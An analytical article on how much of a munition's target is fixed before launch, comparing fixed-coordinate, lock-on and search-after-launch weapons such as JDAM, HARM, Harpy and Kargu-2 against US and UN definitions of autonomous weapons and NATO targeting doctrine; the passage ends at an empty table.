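# How target certainty before launch changes the human role in guided and autonomous munitions

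## What is decided before launch and what is left to the weapon

A guided munition is a missile, bomb, torpedo or small single-use aircraft that can correct its course after a person has released it. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The two groups overlap, and can share an airframe, an engine and much the same sensor. Uses often differ in whether, by the moment of launch, a person has chosen a particular object to strike or only described the kind of object to look for. Armed forces have used both kinds of launch for decades. The difference affects how confidently people can predict what the weapon will hit and what they can still usefully do after launch.

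An attack on air-defence radars, which find aircraft and guide missiles towards them, can begin with or without a particular radar as the target. In the first case, an aircrew picks up a radar's transmissions, judges from the signal what type it is and roughly where it stands, and fires a missile that homes on that signal. In the second, a ground crew knows only that the enemy keeps radars somewhere in a district and leaves them switched off for long stretches. The crew launches a loitering munition, a single-use flying weapon that can wait over an area before it attacks, and the munition dives on a hostile radar when one switches on. Israel's Harpy is the best-known weapon of this sort.

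When the aircrew fires, it knows which radar it intends to destroy. It has evidence that the radar exists and is working, and it can check a map for what stands nearby. Some of this information may be wrong, and while the missile is in flight the radar may stop transmitting or another radar nearby may start up. The ground crew knows which signal will attract the munition, the borders of the district and how long the fuel lasts. It does not know whether the munition will strike anything or, if it does strike a radar, on which street, at what hour and what will be nearby.

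### From fixed coordinates to a searched area

Most launches fall somewhere between these two, and they line up fairly well by how much remains open when the weapon leaves.

A weapon that flies to fixed coordinates leaves the least to be decided after launch. A planner enters the position of a bridge or a bunker, and satellite navigation guides the weapon there. The weapon doesn't need a sensor that can detect the target, but without one it cannot respond to anything at the site. If the target was a lorry that has since driven off, the weapon hits bare ground or whatever has stopped there instead.

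With lock-on before launch, the weapon's sensor is already following the target when the operator fires. A soldier with a shoulder-fired missile holds its sensor on one tank until the sensor tracks it, then pulls the trigger. If the tank moves, the missile follows it, so the soldier chooses the target before launch without fixing the point of impact.

Lock-on after launch is used for targets that are too distant or too well hidden for the missile's sensor to detect at launch. The operator still has a particular target in mind, such as a ship whose position a patrol aircraft has reported. The missile flies towards the ship's expected position, turns on its radar and steers towards a ship it detects. This is usually the ship the operator intended, but when several vessels are close together, the missile may hit a different one.

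A commander may also choose a place, such as a vehicle park or a stretch of road where a column has halted, without choosing a particular vehicle. The weapon then selects one when it arrives. If a recent photograph shows only tanks there, it matters little which one the weapon selects. The last type is the search-after-launch weapon, which a person launches without a particular target and which searches an area for an object of a chosen kind. The munition waiting for a radar is a weapon of this type.

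| Launch | Who fixes the category | Who fixes the individual object | Who fixes the place | Who fixes the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed coordinates | Person | Person, by way of the place | Person | Person, allowing for the flight |
| Lock-on before launch | Person | Person | Target's movement, within the weapon's reach | Person, allowing for the flight |
| Lock-on after launch | Person | Person intends it; weapon has to find it | Person estimates; weapon corrects | Person, allowing for the flight |
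| Chosen place, object open | Person | Weapon, from what is there | Person | Person, roughly |
| Chosen category across an area | Person | Weapon | Person sets the borders; weapon's find settles the spot | Person sets the longest wait; weapon's find settles the moment |

In every row of the table, people choose the category of target. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes a widespread working assumption that autonomous weapons do not define their own sets of targets. They compare what their sensors detect with a target profile supplied by people, which is a stored description such as a radar signal or a shape. This makes "selection", the word most definitions rely on, ambiguous. If selecting a target includes choosing the category, no weapon in the table does it alone. If it means only finding an instance of that category, the weapon in the bottom row does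 all of it, and the definition leaves out the operator's choice. Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, would prefer definitions based on how the operator and the system divide the work.

The rows classify launches, so the same weapon can appear in more than one row. The boundaries between rows are also imprecise. A vehicle park fifty metres across is clearly a chosen place, but a valley with a road through it could count as either a place or an area to search, and no published definition gives a size that separates the two.

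### Three kinds of certainty

An operator who claims to be sure of a target may mean any of three things. Certainty of object means being sure which particular radar the weapon will hit. Certainty of identity means being sure that the radar belongs to an enemy missile battery and is not a decoy or a civilian airport's radar. The legal duty to verify a target mainly concerns this second kind. Certainty at impact means being sure that striking the radar will still be right when the weapon arrives, despite anything that has moved, surrendered or changed hands in the meantime.

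A planner can have certainty of object without certainty of identity. Fixed coordinates give close to full certainty of object for a building but don't help identify it, so if the planner has mistaken a clinic for a headquarters, a more accurate weapon only hits the clinic more reliably. The radar-hunting munition gives its crew no certainty of object at launch, but it has more recent evidence that the radar is working, because it detects the transmission as it dives. An aircrew firing a missile relies on what it detected before launch. The transmission does not show whether an ambulance is parked beside the radar.

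Certainty at impact also depends on what makes the target lawful to attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) separates objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars, from objects that become military objectives through their use, purpose or location. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time but has gone back to ordinary passengers before the strike. Even if someone identified that bus correctly and launched a weapon that hit it, the strike would be an attack on a civilian object. A tank seldom changes its status in this way, so the ICRC wants to confine autonomous weapons to objectives that are military by nature. The reasoning is sound, though the ICRC offers no count of actual strikes to support it. Such a limit would make a target's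 status less likely to change before impact, but operators would still not know in advance which tank the weapon will hit.

### Where the official definitions draw the line

United States policy distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by whether an operator has selected the specific targets. Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), a weapon is autonomous if it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" after someone has activated it. A semi-autonomous system is intended to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator". Activation is the last human input the weapon needs. For a munition, it is often the launch itself. An operator activates Phalanx, the rapid-fire gun that protects warships from incoming missiles, by switching it to automatic mode.

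Under the directive, the first three rows of the table are semi-autonomous and the last is autonomous. Munitions that lock on after launch count as semi-autonomous provided that crews follow tactics and procedures that make it likely that the sensor, when it switches on, will have only the chosen target in view. Their classification therefore depends partly on how people use them. Cases where the operator chooses a place but leaves the object open are harder to classify. Such an attack looks semi-autonomous if the vehicles in the park count as a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, and autonomous if the operator selected only the park.

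These definitions date from January 2023 and may not last. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS. The deadline passed in early September, and although a new text may exist, none had come to light by early December.

A Group of Governmental Experts drafted the United Nations text in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty restricting particular arms. Paragraph 1 of the group's draft of 5 June 2026, which Sari quotes, characterizes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons joined with other technology so that the whole can "identify, select, and engage a target" without its human operator stepping in. Sub-paragraph 1A excludes a system when the people who plan, decide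 on or carry out the attack themselves determine the specific target or specific group of targets. Setting the parameters of a target does not exclude a system. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December 2025 version, already included this point.

Much then depends on the word "group", since all the enemy tanks in a valley are a group of some kind. The delegates argued over this on 1 September, by which time the passage had become paragraph 25. In the automatic transcript of that session, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Norway's delegate said that a vehicle with a known number plate is a specific target. A convoy of tanks moving down a particular road is a specific group, because its members share a place and a time even though nobody has singled them out individually, while being an enemy vehicle is only a trait. Norway also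 said that the exclusion would not cover three individually chosen combatants in different parts of the battlefield, which is odd, since a person has picked each of them.

The chair settled most of this shortly before the group adopted the text. According to the United Nations transcript of his statement, a formation that personnel have identified counts as a specific group, but a class of targets within which the system itself determines what to engage does not. A weapon sent against such a class therefore still falls within the characterization. Fixed-coordinate and lock-on launches fall outside it and search-after-launch weapons fall inside, much as under the American definitions. The chair added that the text covers systems based on what they can do, whatever their designers' purpose. The American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon instead relies on the word "intended".

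The delegates also disagreed about the last column of the table. One proposal would have required personnel to determine the moment of engagement as well as the target before a system could fall outside the definition. Israel objected that the essential question is who determines the target, and that a human who has done so has already made the critical judgement. China pointed out that some weapons dating back to the First World War are set off by the target, so their users cannot know the moment in advance, and warned that the added requirement would cover many weapons that nobody regards as autonomous. Britain preferred to refer to the circumstances of engagement, but Singapore replied that a state can only anticipate circumstances, since it does not control the weather or the enemy. Israel treated certainty of object as sufficient. The proposal it opposed would also have required some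 certainty at impact, and Singapore's reply explains why that certainty can never be complete at launch.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Paragraph 25, which the chair had called a "working characterization", is not binding. In November, the 128 states at the treaty's review conference agreed to spend two years drafting an instrument, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). But nearly 100 countries had wanted negotiations on a binding ban.

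### Why "in the loop" is a poor guide

Outside these texts, people usually describe human control of weapons by saying where a person stands in relation to a "loop". A person is "in the loop" if the weapon cannot attack without that person's approval, "on the loop" if the person watches and can step in, and "out of the loop" otherwise. This scale suits a drone whose pilot sees what its camera sees, but it fits much of the ordinary arsenal poorly because no one can control many of those weapons after launch.

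Weapons have guided themselves to targets after launch since the 1940s. In 1943 Germany and the United States began using torpedoes that steered towards the noise of a ship's propellers, and German submarine crews learned to dive and keep quiet after firing in case the torpedo homed in on their own submarine. The US Navy's Bat, a glide bomb of 1945, carried a radar that the crew locked on to a ship before release. From the 1970s fire-and-forget missiles such as the American Maverick made the practice routine. The pilot locked the missile's camera on to a vehicle, fired and turned away.

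Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues for dropping talk of a "loop" altogether, because it implies continuous supervision of each weapon, which existing guided missiles do not have. He worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote Directive 3000.09, and he points out that the phrase "human in the loop" appears nowhere in it. The directive requires appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force, meaning an informed decision by an accountable person before launch. Yet a defence official told the news outlet NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". Horowitz says officials make such statements because they switch between two meanings of the phrase, a commander who authorizes a mission and an operator who supervises a single shot.

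He is right about supervision. A missile fired at a known radar and a munition sent to wait for an unknown one may both be impossible to recall, so classifying them by the human's place in the loop would group them together, although their crews knew very different things at launch. He also imagines an air-to-air missile that uses image recognition to look for a target after launch, when no one can overrule it. He likens it to today's radar-guided missiles because a commander still authorizes force and an operator still fires, and the only change is a smarter sensor. But this comparison holds only if the operator had a particular aircraft in mind and the sensor's job is to find it. If the missile may attack any aircraft that fits its profile, the weapon now chooses the individual target instead of the operator, even though the same people gave the same approvals.

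## Weapons aimed at a target chosen before launch

Before an aircrew can have a particular target in mind, someone has to find it, identify it and decide that it is worth attacking. NATO's 2021 targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, sets out this work as a cycle that starts with the commander's aims and ends with a damage assessment. Sari describes the cycle as a series of filters. Staff start with a large pool of candidates and discard some at each stage, so no single moment counts as the "selection". The result is a designated target, a particular object, person or group that a human has chosen before launch.

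### From discovery to positive identification

Suppose analysts suspect that a warehouse on the edge of a town holds artillery shells. They can consider it further as a target only if it belongs to a class, such as military supply and storage, that NATO's governing body, the North Atlantic Council, has approved for the operation. In the discovery step, they locate the warehouse and recognize it as something of interest, but they have not yet confirmed what it holds.

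In target development, analysts turn the suspicion into a file that records the building's identity, location, function, significance and physical description. The file provides certainty of object because it distinguishes the building from its neighbours. It also contains a first claim about identity, that the building stores ammunition. NATO expects this work to go quickly for an obvious military object and to take more time and intelligence when the target is complex or close to civilian buildings. The analysts then work out how losing the warehouse would affect the enemy and how the enemy might make up for the loss. This mostly tests whether a strike is worthwhile, but it can also expose a mistake, since a warehouse that supplies no guns may not store ammunition.

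During quality control, intelligence staff at least one level of command above the task force coordinate a check of the file's accuracy and seek wider agreement among intelligence specialists about what the building does. This review adds more confidence when reviewers have separate evidence, such as other photographs, that may reveal an error. If they consult the database that the first analyst used, they will probably repeat the error.

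Validation mainly decides whether forces may attack the warehouse. A board under the commander or a delegate, with operations, intelligence and legal staff, assesses whether an attack would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law and the rules of engagement. It also considers how credible the sources are. If the warehouse passes, the board adds it to a list of valid targets, perhaps with a restriction on when or how anyone may attack it. A separate no-strike list holds objects that law or policy protects. According to the doctrine, calling something a "target" does not make it lawful to attack, and a legal assessment must still come before any strike.

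Specialists then measure the warehouse's exact coordinates, choose a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians. NATO cannot measure the coordinates itself, so it relies on member states. Finally, the commander approves a prioritized list of targets, which serves as a formal order to attack. Approval settles who is responsible and which targets come first, but it adds little new evidence about the building, so a file with many signatures may still rest on a single original observation.

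Positive identification is the last check that a target is valid before it is struck. NATO asks for "reasonable certainty", which is separate from the legal standard, about both the target's function and its location. For example, someone must be reasonably sure that the enemy uses a building as an ammunition store and that the building at the given coordinates is the one in the file. Crews can use what they see, electronic signals or systems that distinguish friend from foe. Because this check comes late, it also gives some assurance that the target will still be valid at impact. A drone overhead might show that lorries have stopped coming and families are now sheltering inside. The attack should then stop, provided someone is still able to stop it.

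### When a target appears suddenly

If a missile launcher drives out of a tunnel and will be gone in half an hour, staff do not have time for the full targeting cycle. NATO uses dynamic targeting for objects that staff did not detect, locate or select in time for that cycle. Sensor operators find the launcher, fix its position and watch it continuously. Meanwhile, staff check the restrictions, estimate the risk to civilians, assign a weapon and obtain final approval. They apply much the same criteria as for the warehouse, but with less paperwork. American doctrine, which Sari quotes, allows for less detailed descriptions of these targets.

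Much of the speed comes from decisions that the commander made earlier. NATO's doctrine includes a sample table for time-sensitive targets, with a row for a loaded Scud launcher, a vehicle that carries a ballistic missile. In that row, the task force commander approves the attack, intelligence and operations staff contribute to the identification, and collateral damage must stay within a set level. If the launcher is within range of NATO forces or important infrastructure, the instruction is to attack at once with any available weapon. By the time a launcher appears, the commander has already decided that launchers are worth attacking, but staff still have to establish that this vehicle is a launcher and that it is loaded. The commander also sets the minimum evidence in advance, and may require confirmation from several sensors if the vehicle is in a town.

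The compressed procedure makes people less certain only in some respects. Fewer people have reviewed the launcher than the warehouse, but someone is watching the launcher now, while some of the evidence on the warehouse may be months old. Certainty of object is therefore high for the launcher, and so is certainty at impact if the weapon arrives quickly. But the procedure leaves less time for an outsider to question what the vehicle really is. NATO has a separate category, combat engagement, for action too immediate for either procedure, and its targeting rules do not limit self-defence.

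### What the weapon still does

Weapons reach a designated target in different ways. The simplest is to fly to stored coordinates. The Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), an American kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one, uses satellite signals and motion sensors to calculate the bomb's position, then moves its fins to steer it towards the coordinates. Sari classes such weapons as having no ability to select a target. The bomb has no information about the warehouse except its coordinates, so any error in them shifts the point of impact.

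A laser-guided bomb relies on a person for longer. Someone on the ground or in an aircraft points a laser at the target, and the bomb detects the reflected light and steers towards it. If the target is a lorry, the person can keep the laser on it as it moves. If a bus pulls up beside the lorry, the person may be able to shift the laser to empty ground while the bomb still has enough height and speed to follow. Smoke or cloud can block the laser, and a person who has misidentified the lorry will guide the bomb accurately to the wrong vehicle. American policy treats these weapons as munitions that an operator guides manually, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

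With lock-on before launch, the operator's role usually ends earlier. Once the operator has checked what the sensor is following and fired, the weapon does not need to find the target, but it may lose it. If a tank passes behind a burning vehicle, for example, the sensor may stay on the fire when the tank comes out the other side. The operator's check therefore gives strong certainty about which object the weapon is following at launch, but somewhat less about which object it will hit.

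Lock-on after launch also leaves the weapon to find the target. The American Mk-24, a noise-seeking torpedo from 1943, is an early example. Aircraft dropped it near a German submarine that had just dived, and underwater microphones around the torpedo's middle picked up the submarine's noise (CNAS, 2021). The aircrew had a particular submarine in mind and could expect the torpedo to find it, because a second submarine was unlikely to be close by.

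The United States generalized this reasoning in *The Autonomy Aspect of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a working paper it submitted to the Geneva group in September 2025. According to a passage that Sari quotes, the operator generally fires when he or she "anticipates" that the weapon will find and lock on to the intended target. The United States concludes that it makes sense to exclude such weapons from the characterization of lethal autonomous weapons.

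The argument is convincing as long as the expectation is well founded. But the missile itself has only an approximate position, some description of what to look for and limits on where it may look. If the patrol aircraft reported the ship's position wrongly, or the ship has sailed out of the sensor's view, the missile may find nothing, or it may find another ship that fits the description equally well. In either case, the missile can work as designed and still miss the operator's target.

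An operator's expectation of what the missile will hit can also be too loose from the start. Sari notes that if the operator widens the release parameters so that the sensor may pick up any member of a class within an area, the launch starts to become a search for a target. This can happen with an unaltered missile. An operator who expects it to hit "one of the destroyers out there", rather than "that destroyer", has described a target but not designated one. No official text gives a minimum probability that separates the two. A sensible test is whether the operator would regard a strike on a different destroyer as a mistake.

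*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points out that common definitions of autonomous weapons are broad enough to include anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmissions. Sari excludes these missiles when the crew fires at a specific radar, so the classification depends on what the crew knew, not only on the weapon's hardware.

In *From Land Mines to Drones, Tech Has Driven Fears About Autonomous Arms* (Lipton, 2023), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official and author of *Army of None*, compares homing munitions to a police attack dog that an officer sends after a suspect, and says they have "limited autonomy". The comparison fits lock-on weapons well, since the officer picks the suspect and the dog only has to catch him. It overstates the crew's control in one respect, because an officer can call a dog back and, as Lipton notes, crews generally cannot recall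 a homing munition.

### Two strikes that reached the chosen target

On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided JDAM bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The bombs killed three Chinese journalists and injured about twenty other people. The planners believed the building was the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, a Yugoslav agency that dealt in arms. The directorate was a few hundred metres away.

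George Tenet, then director of the CIA, gave the official explanation to a committee of the US House of Representatives that July. The CIA had the directorate's street address but no reliable position for it. An officer estimated the position by comparing house numbers with those on parallel streets, a method soldiers use to navigate across country but which does not work for city addresses. The estimate placed the directorate at the embassy's site. The reviewers then checked the location against military and intelligence databases, none of which held the embassy's correct position, although it had moved there in 1996. One intelligence officer questioned whether the building was the directorate, but the strike went ahead. China rejected the explanation. Tenet was explaining his own agency's mistake, though his account is detailed and unflattering to the agency.

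If he was right, the planners had certainty of object but not certainty of identity. The bombs hit the building the planners had chosen, but the planners had misidentified it. NATO later divided positive identification into function and location. In those terms, the planners were wrong about the directorate's location, though they could have been entirely right about what it did. More reviewers did not help, because the databases they relied on all lacked the one fact that would have exposed the error. A no-strike list has the same weakness, because it cannot protect an embassy that it lists at an old address.

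The other case involved almost no review. On 24 March 2003, in the first week of the invasion of Iraq, an American F-16 fired an anti-radiation missile at a US Army Patriot air-defence battery south of Najaf. American military officials said the battery's radar had locked on to the aircraft, which the pilot took as a threat. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody. The day before, another Patriot battery had shot down a British Tornado and killed both its crew, so pilots had reason to fear a radar lock even if they suspected the radar was American. The public account is much less detailed than the one for Belgrade and does not establish exactly what the pilot's instruments showed.

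Here, too, the pilot was certain of the object but not of its identity. He fired at a radar that was transmitting, and the missile hit it. The transmission was good evidence that a radar was following the aircraft, but it did not show whose radar it was. A pilot who believes a missile is about to be fired at him has only seconds to decide, which is too little time for a board to review the target. Information provided before take-off could have helped, such as an accurate map of friendly batteries and a quick way to ask one of them to switch off.

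In Belgrade and near Najaf, the people who chose the target lacked the correct position of something they had to avoid. Both a long procedure and a split-second decision can fail for lack of the same kind of information. These two cases can't show how often designated strikes go wrong, because each became known only because it went so badly wrong.

### A radar on a school

Even a crew that has correctly identified an enemy radar may not know what is underneath it. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Michael Horowitz described to Schneider a pilot who fires at what he believes is a legitimate enemy radar. The missile flies some distance, turns on its sensor, detects a radar and destroys it, with no human supervision after launch. The radar might be on the roof of a school or a hospital. Horowitz used the example to show how much autonomy armed forces already accept, and he considers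 such missiles far better than the area bombing of the Second World War. That comparison is fair, but people in the building are still at risk, because the radar signal that the sensor follows carries no information about what is below.

When planners know where the radar is, they can check its position against the no-strike list. Under NATO doctrine, a school that the Council or the alliance's top commander has put on that list stays there until the responsible authority approves its removal, even if the enemy has begun to use it. The doctrine also says that a hospital that houses an enemy command post but still treats patients keeps its protected status and counts as dual-use. A school with a radar on its roof raises the same difficulty if it is still holding classes.

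When the target is chosen before launch, analysts can estimate the likely harm to civilians. NATO uses a method from the United States that accounts for the target's surroundings, the type of weapon, the method of attack and the time of day. If the target is a radar near a school, a strike at three in the morning may spare the pupils but could still harm a caretaker or a family sheltering in the gym. The planners might also choose a smaller warhead, restrict the attack to certain hours, or leave the radar alone and route aircraft around it. The estimate informs the commander, who must still judge whether the harm would be excessive.

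All of this requires the crew to know the target's position accurately before launch. If they know only that a signal is coming from somewhere in a district, they can see from a map that the district has a school, but not that the radar is on top of it. A commander can require a recent photograph of the site before anyone fires, though this lets some radars get away. If the radar is on a lorry, the photograph shows only the place where the lorry was parked at the time.

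## Weapons that search for a target after launch

When a mobile radar stays silent, planners have no location to put in a target file. American aircrews faced this problem in the Vietnam War, where surface-to-air missiles shot down more than 200 of their aircraft. One response was the "Wild Weasel" mission, in which one aircraft drew a missile battery into turning on its radar so that others could attack it. According to Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*, these missions partly inspired the loitering munition, which both searches for and attacks a target without putting a pilot at risk. Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) began developing the Harpy for this role in the 1980s.

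### The Harpy's flight

In a standard Harpy attack, people make all their decisions before the weapon leaves its canister. Someone approves hostile air-defence radars as a class of target. Specialists build the target profile, a library of the signals that known enemy radars emit. Someone also sets how closely a signal must fit an entry in the library to count as a match. A planner chooses the launch time and the search area, where the weapon may look for targets and attack them. Because fuel is limited, the launch time also determines how late the weapon can strike. The final human decision is to launch.

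From then on the weapon works alone. It flies to the area and circles there until its receiver picks up a radar transmission, which the onboard computer compares with the library. If an entry fits closely enough, the weapon dives at the source and explodes; otherwise it keeps circling. If the radar switches off during the dive, the weapon breaks off and resumes circling, as Watts and Bode report in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (2023). An enemy crew can therefore save its radar by turning it off, but the radar then cannot guide missiles, which still benefits the attacker.

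The weapon determines whether a transmission counts as a match, which radar it attacks, when it dives and whether it breaks off. It applies human-written rules to a signal that nobody on the launching side has examined. In Sari's account, it strikes as soon as it confirms a match. Suppose an old radar guarding an empty depot switches on a minute before a modern one that threatens aircraft. If both are in the weapon's library, it dives on the old one. The crew would have preferred to attack the modern radar but did not choose between the two.

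IAI's sales brochure *HARPY* (2025) calls the weapon "fully autonomous and independent". This fits the sequence above, but not every version or use of the weapon. Watts and Bode record that IAI also developed a datalink through which an operator could designate a target from a distance. Even so, the Harpy is unusual. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, the report that the catalogue accompanies, says manufacturers present most loitering munitions as needing an operator's approval before they strike. Taiwan's Chien Hsiang, which looks much like the Harpy and also hunts radars, may be another exception.

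### Two and a half hours or nine

Published figures for how long a Harpy can fly differ by a factor of more than three. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) got one of the low figures, at least 2.7 hours, by dividing a maximum range of 500 km by a top speed of 185 km/h. This is a minimum because a weapon that covers the same distance more slowly stays up longer. Brookings gives another low figure, 2.5 hours, with a distance of more than 300 miles (about 480 km), and seems to have used a similar calculation.

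The highest figure given for the endurance of the Harpy, an Israeli weapon, is nine hours, the maximum mission length on *HARPY*, the product page of the American company Palladyne Aerospace & Defense. Watts and Bode took the same figure from IAI's website as it stood at the start of 2023. IAI's current Harpy brochure mentions "extended loitering capability" without giving hours, but IAI's *HAROP* (2025) lists nine hours for the Harop, a related munition that an operator guides by camera. When IAI unveiled the Harpy NG, a new version of the Harpy, in 2016, it said it had put an improved radar-seeking sensor into the Harop's airframe, partly so the weapon could circle for longer.

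The figure of at least two and a half hours therefore most likely describes the original Harpy, and the figure of up to nine hours the Harpy NG. But Defense Update's *IAI Introduces New Loitering Weapons for Anti-Radiation, Precision strike* (2016) put the NG's loitering time at about six hours. That figure may exclude the flight to the search area, or IAI may have raised its own figure since. IAI lists at least 80 minutes for the smaller Mini Harpy, a separate product.

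Flying time also includes the trip to the search area, so it is longer than searching time. At the speed and range that Scharre and Horowitz used, a Harpy sent to an area 200 km away would take about 65 minutes to get there and have a little over an hour and a half left to search. The Washington policy institute CEPA probably overstates the Harpy's search time when it credits the weapon with up to nine hours over a specific area, since Palladyne's nine-hour figure covers the whole mission.

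### Why a HARM crew needs a radar first

The American High-speed Anti-Radiation Missile, or HARM, also homes on radar transmissions. Scharre and Horowitz put its maximum range at 90 km and top speed at over 1,200 km/h, so it stays in the air for only about four and a half minutes. By their figures, an original Harpy flies 36 times as long, and a nine-hour version would fly 120 times as long. They point out that the sensor and software of a loitering munition may be no more sophisticated than those of a homing missile. The weapons differ mainly in how long they can search and how much ground they can cover.

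A HARM crew needs good information about its target before launch, because a missile fired into a district where no radar is transmitting will probably come down before one switches on, wasting an expensive weapon. The crew could still fire at a suspected missile site and hope that its radar comes on within the next few minutes, so Scharre and Horowitz slightly overstate the case when they conclude that the person firing a homing munition must know the specific target, "otherwise the munition is useless". But the crew would be gambling on a particular site and would have good reason to gather better information first. A Harpy crew has much less reason to do so, because its weapon can stay in the air and wait for a radar to switch on.

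Brookings compares a munition of this kind to an airborne mine, since both stay in place until something with the right characteristics comes along. The comparison is right in that the user of either weapon does not choose the individual victim. Sari objects that a mine waits passively to be set off, whereas a Harpy actively searches. A person who lays a mine also usually knows where it will explode, while a Harpy may explode anywhere in its search area.

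Scharre and Horowitz describe a sea mine that releases a torpedo to pursue a passing ship. They give the example of the PMK-2, which was in Russian and Chinese service when they wrote, and consider such mines closer to loitering munitions than to ordinary mines. A submarine crew could fire an identical torpedo at a ship it has chosen, but when the mine releases the torpedo, nobody has chosen the ship it attacks.

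### A search that lasts seconds

Anti-tank weapons with sensor-fuzed submunitions also search for targets, but so briefly that the crew has to find the tanks first. The American CBU-105 is a bomb that opens above a group of vehicles and scatters smaller munitions, each with its own sensors. As a submunition falls, it scans a small patch of ground for a few seconds and attacks a vehicle if it detects one.

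Nobody assigns each submunition a particular tank, so if eight tanks stand in a field, the crew cannot say beforehand which will survive. The crew does know that the eight tanks are there, however, and Scharre and Horowitz argue that the weapon would be of little use without that knowledge. The submunitions cannot circle or search across several kilometres, so if the crew released them over countryside where tanks might or might not be hiding, they would almost certainly land without finding anything. Scharre and Horowitz therefore class the whole weapon as one that a person aims at a specific group of targets.

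The classification is reasonable for a compact group of tanks that someone has just observed. It depends on the tanks still being there and on nothing else having joined them, since a farm lorry that stopped among them would also be in the area the weapon searches. Still, that area is nearly the same as the one the crew knows about. The Harpy, by contrast, can search a whole district about which the crew knows very little.

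### The SPICE-250 and the missing target

In June 2019 Rafael, another Israeli manufacturer, announced that its SPICE-250 guided bomb could recognize targets automatically. Before the strike, software learns what a type of target looks like, which introduces its own sources of error. On the way to the target area, the pilot selects a target type and assigns a target to each bomb. The bomb then compares its camera images with what the software has learned and steers to the assigned target, with or without an operator supervising.

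Used this way, the SPICE-250 locks on after launch to an object the pilot has already chosen, and its recognition software helps it reach that object rather than search for a target independently. The target can therefore be less uncertain at launch for a bomb with advanced image recognition than for a Harpy, which does little more than compare radio signals with a list.

A difficulty arises if the assigned target leaves before the bomb arrives, for example when a pilot allocates four bombs to four missile launchers and one launcher drives away. According to Rafael statements cited by Sari, the user's policy and rules of engagement determine whether the bomb may then attack something else. In 2019 the company described automatic selection of a second target as a possible later upgrade.

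If an air force did allow it, the fourth bomb might hit a fifth launcher that the pilot had never seen. The pilot would have chosen the original target and left the bomb to select a substitute. Sari concludes that operators can move the boundary between human and machine selection without changing the weapon's basic design.

Watts and Bode report that an operator can program the Harpy NG in advance to attack a secondary target or crash in a set place if it cannot find its designated target. If a planner has also named the secondary target, a person has chosen both objects, but if the instruction is to attack any radar in the library, the flight becomes a search once the first radar fails to appear.

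Sari also uses the SPICE-250 as the model for a hypothetical case that goes much further. A commander sends a similar weapon to search an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns without knowing where any of them are. People have already set these two target categories, how closely an object must match them and the criteria for ranking. The weapon sorts what it detects into the categories, ranks the objects that qualify, distributes its attack among them and tracks the chosen ones until impact. Sari invented this case to test how the legal duty to verify a target might be divided, not to describe how any air force uses the bomb.

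The hypothetical weapon differs most from the Harpy in ranking the targets it finds. A Harpy attacks when it finds a match, so chance largely determines which radar it hits. The hypothetical weapon compares several objects before attacking one, which is closer to what people ordinarily mean by selecting. This might produce a better choice, since the weapon could pass over the old radar at the empty depot and attack the modern one. But whoever wrote the ranking criteria would have needed to foresee, before launch, which differences between targets would matter.

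### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Many accounts of autonomous weapons cite an attack in Libya in March 2020 as the first in which a machine hunted people on its own. Forces loyal to the internationally recognized government in Tripoli were pursuing retreating fighters of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. The weapon was the Kargu-2, a small armed quadcopter from the Turkish company STM. The story comes from the UN Panel of Experts (2021), which was investigating breaches of the arms embargo on Libya.

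According to a press article in the AI Incident Database, the panel wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" the fighters. The panel added that people had programmed the autonomous systems to attack without needing a data connection to an operator, and called this "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". Middle East Eye's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* quotes another passage about "continual harassment" of the fighters during their retreat.

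These passages do not establish whether a Kargu-2 chose a target by itself. The "or" in the first passage means that remotely piloted drones may have carried out the attacks. The remark about data connections describes what the weapon could do, but an operator may still have had a connection and used it. A missile that locks on before launch also needs no connection, even though a person has chosen its target. "Find" does suggest a search, but an operator might have picked out one lorry on a screen and left the Kargu-2 to follow it. The operator might instead have sent it to look for any vehicle or person in an area. The quoted passages are consistent with both and do not specify a target profile.

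It is also unclear whether a Kargu-2 killed anyone. According to the press article, the panel did not report whether there were casualties. Brookings reports significant casualties from an attack on a convoy by drones that "may have included" a Kargu-2, so another weapon could have caused them. Brookings also considers it hard to say definitively whether a machine made the decision to kill.

The evidence that the weapon was in Libya is firmer. The panel listed the transfer of the Kargu-2, which it identified on 27 May 2020, as an embargo violation and held Turkey responsible. It also listed a Harpy. To show that a Kargu-2 had selected its own target, investigators would need further evidence, such as the mission settings, the weapon's records or testimony from the person who launched it. Without such evidence, the Libyan case is weak evidence about how autonomous weapons perform in combat,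 and it cannot establish that an autonomous attack on people took place.

### What the launching crew has chosen

| Launch | Category | Place | Period | Individual object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
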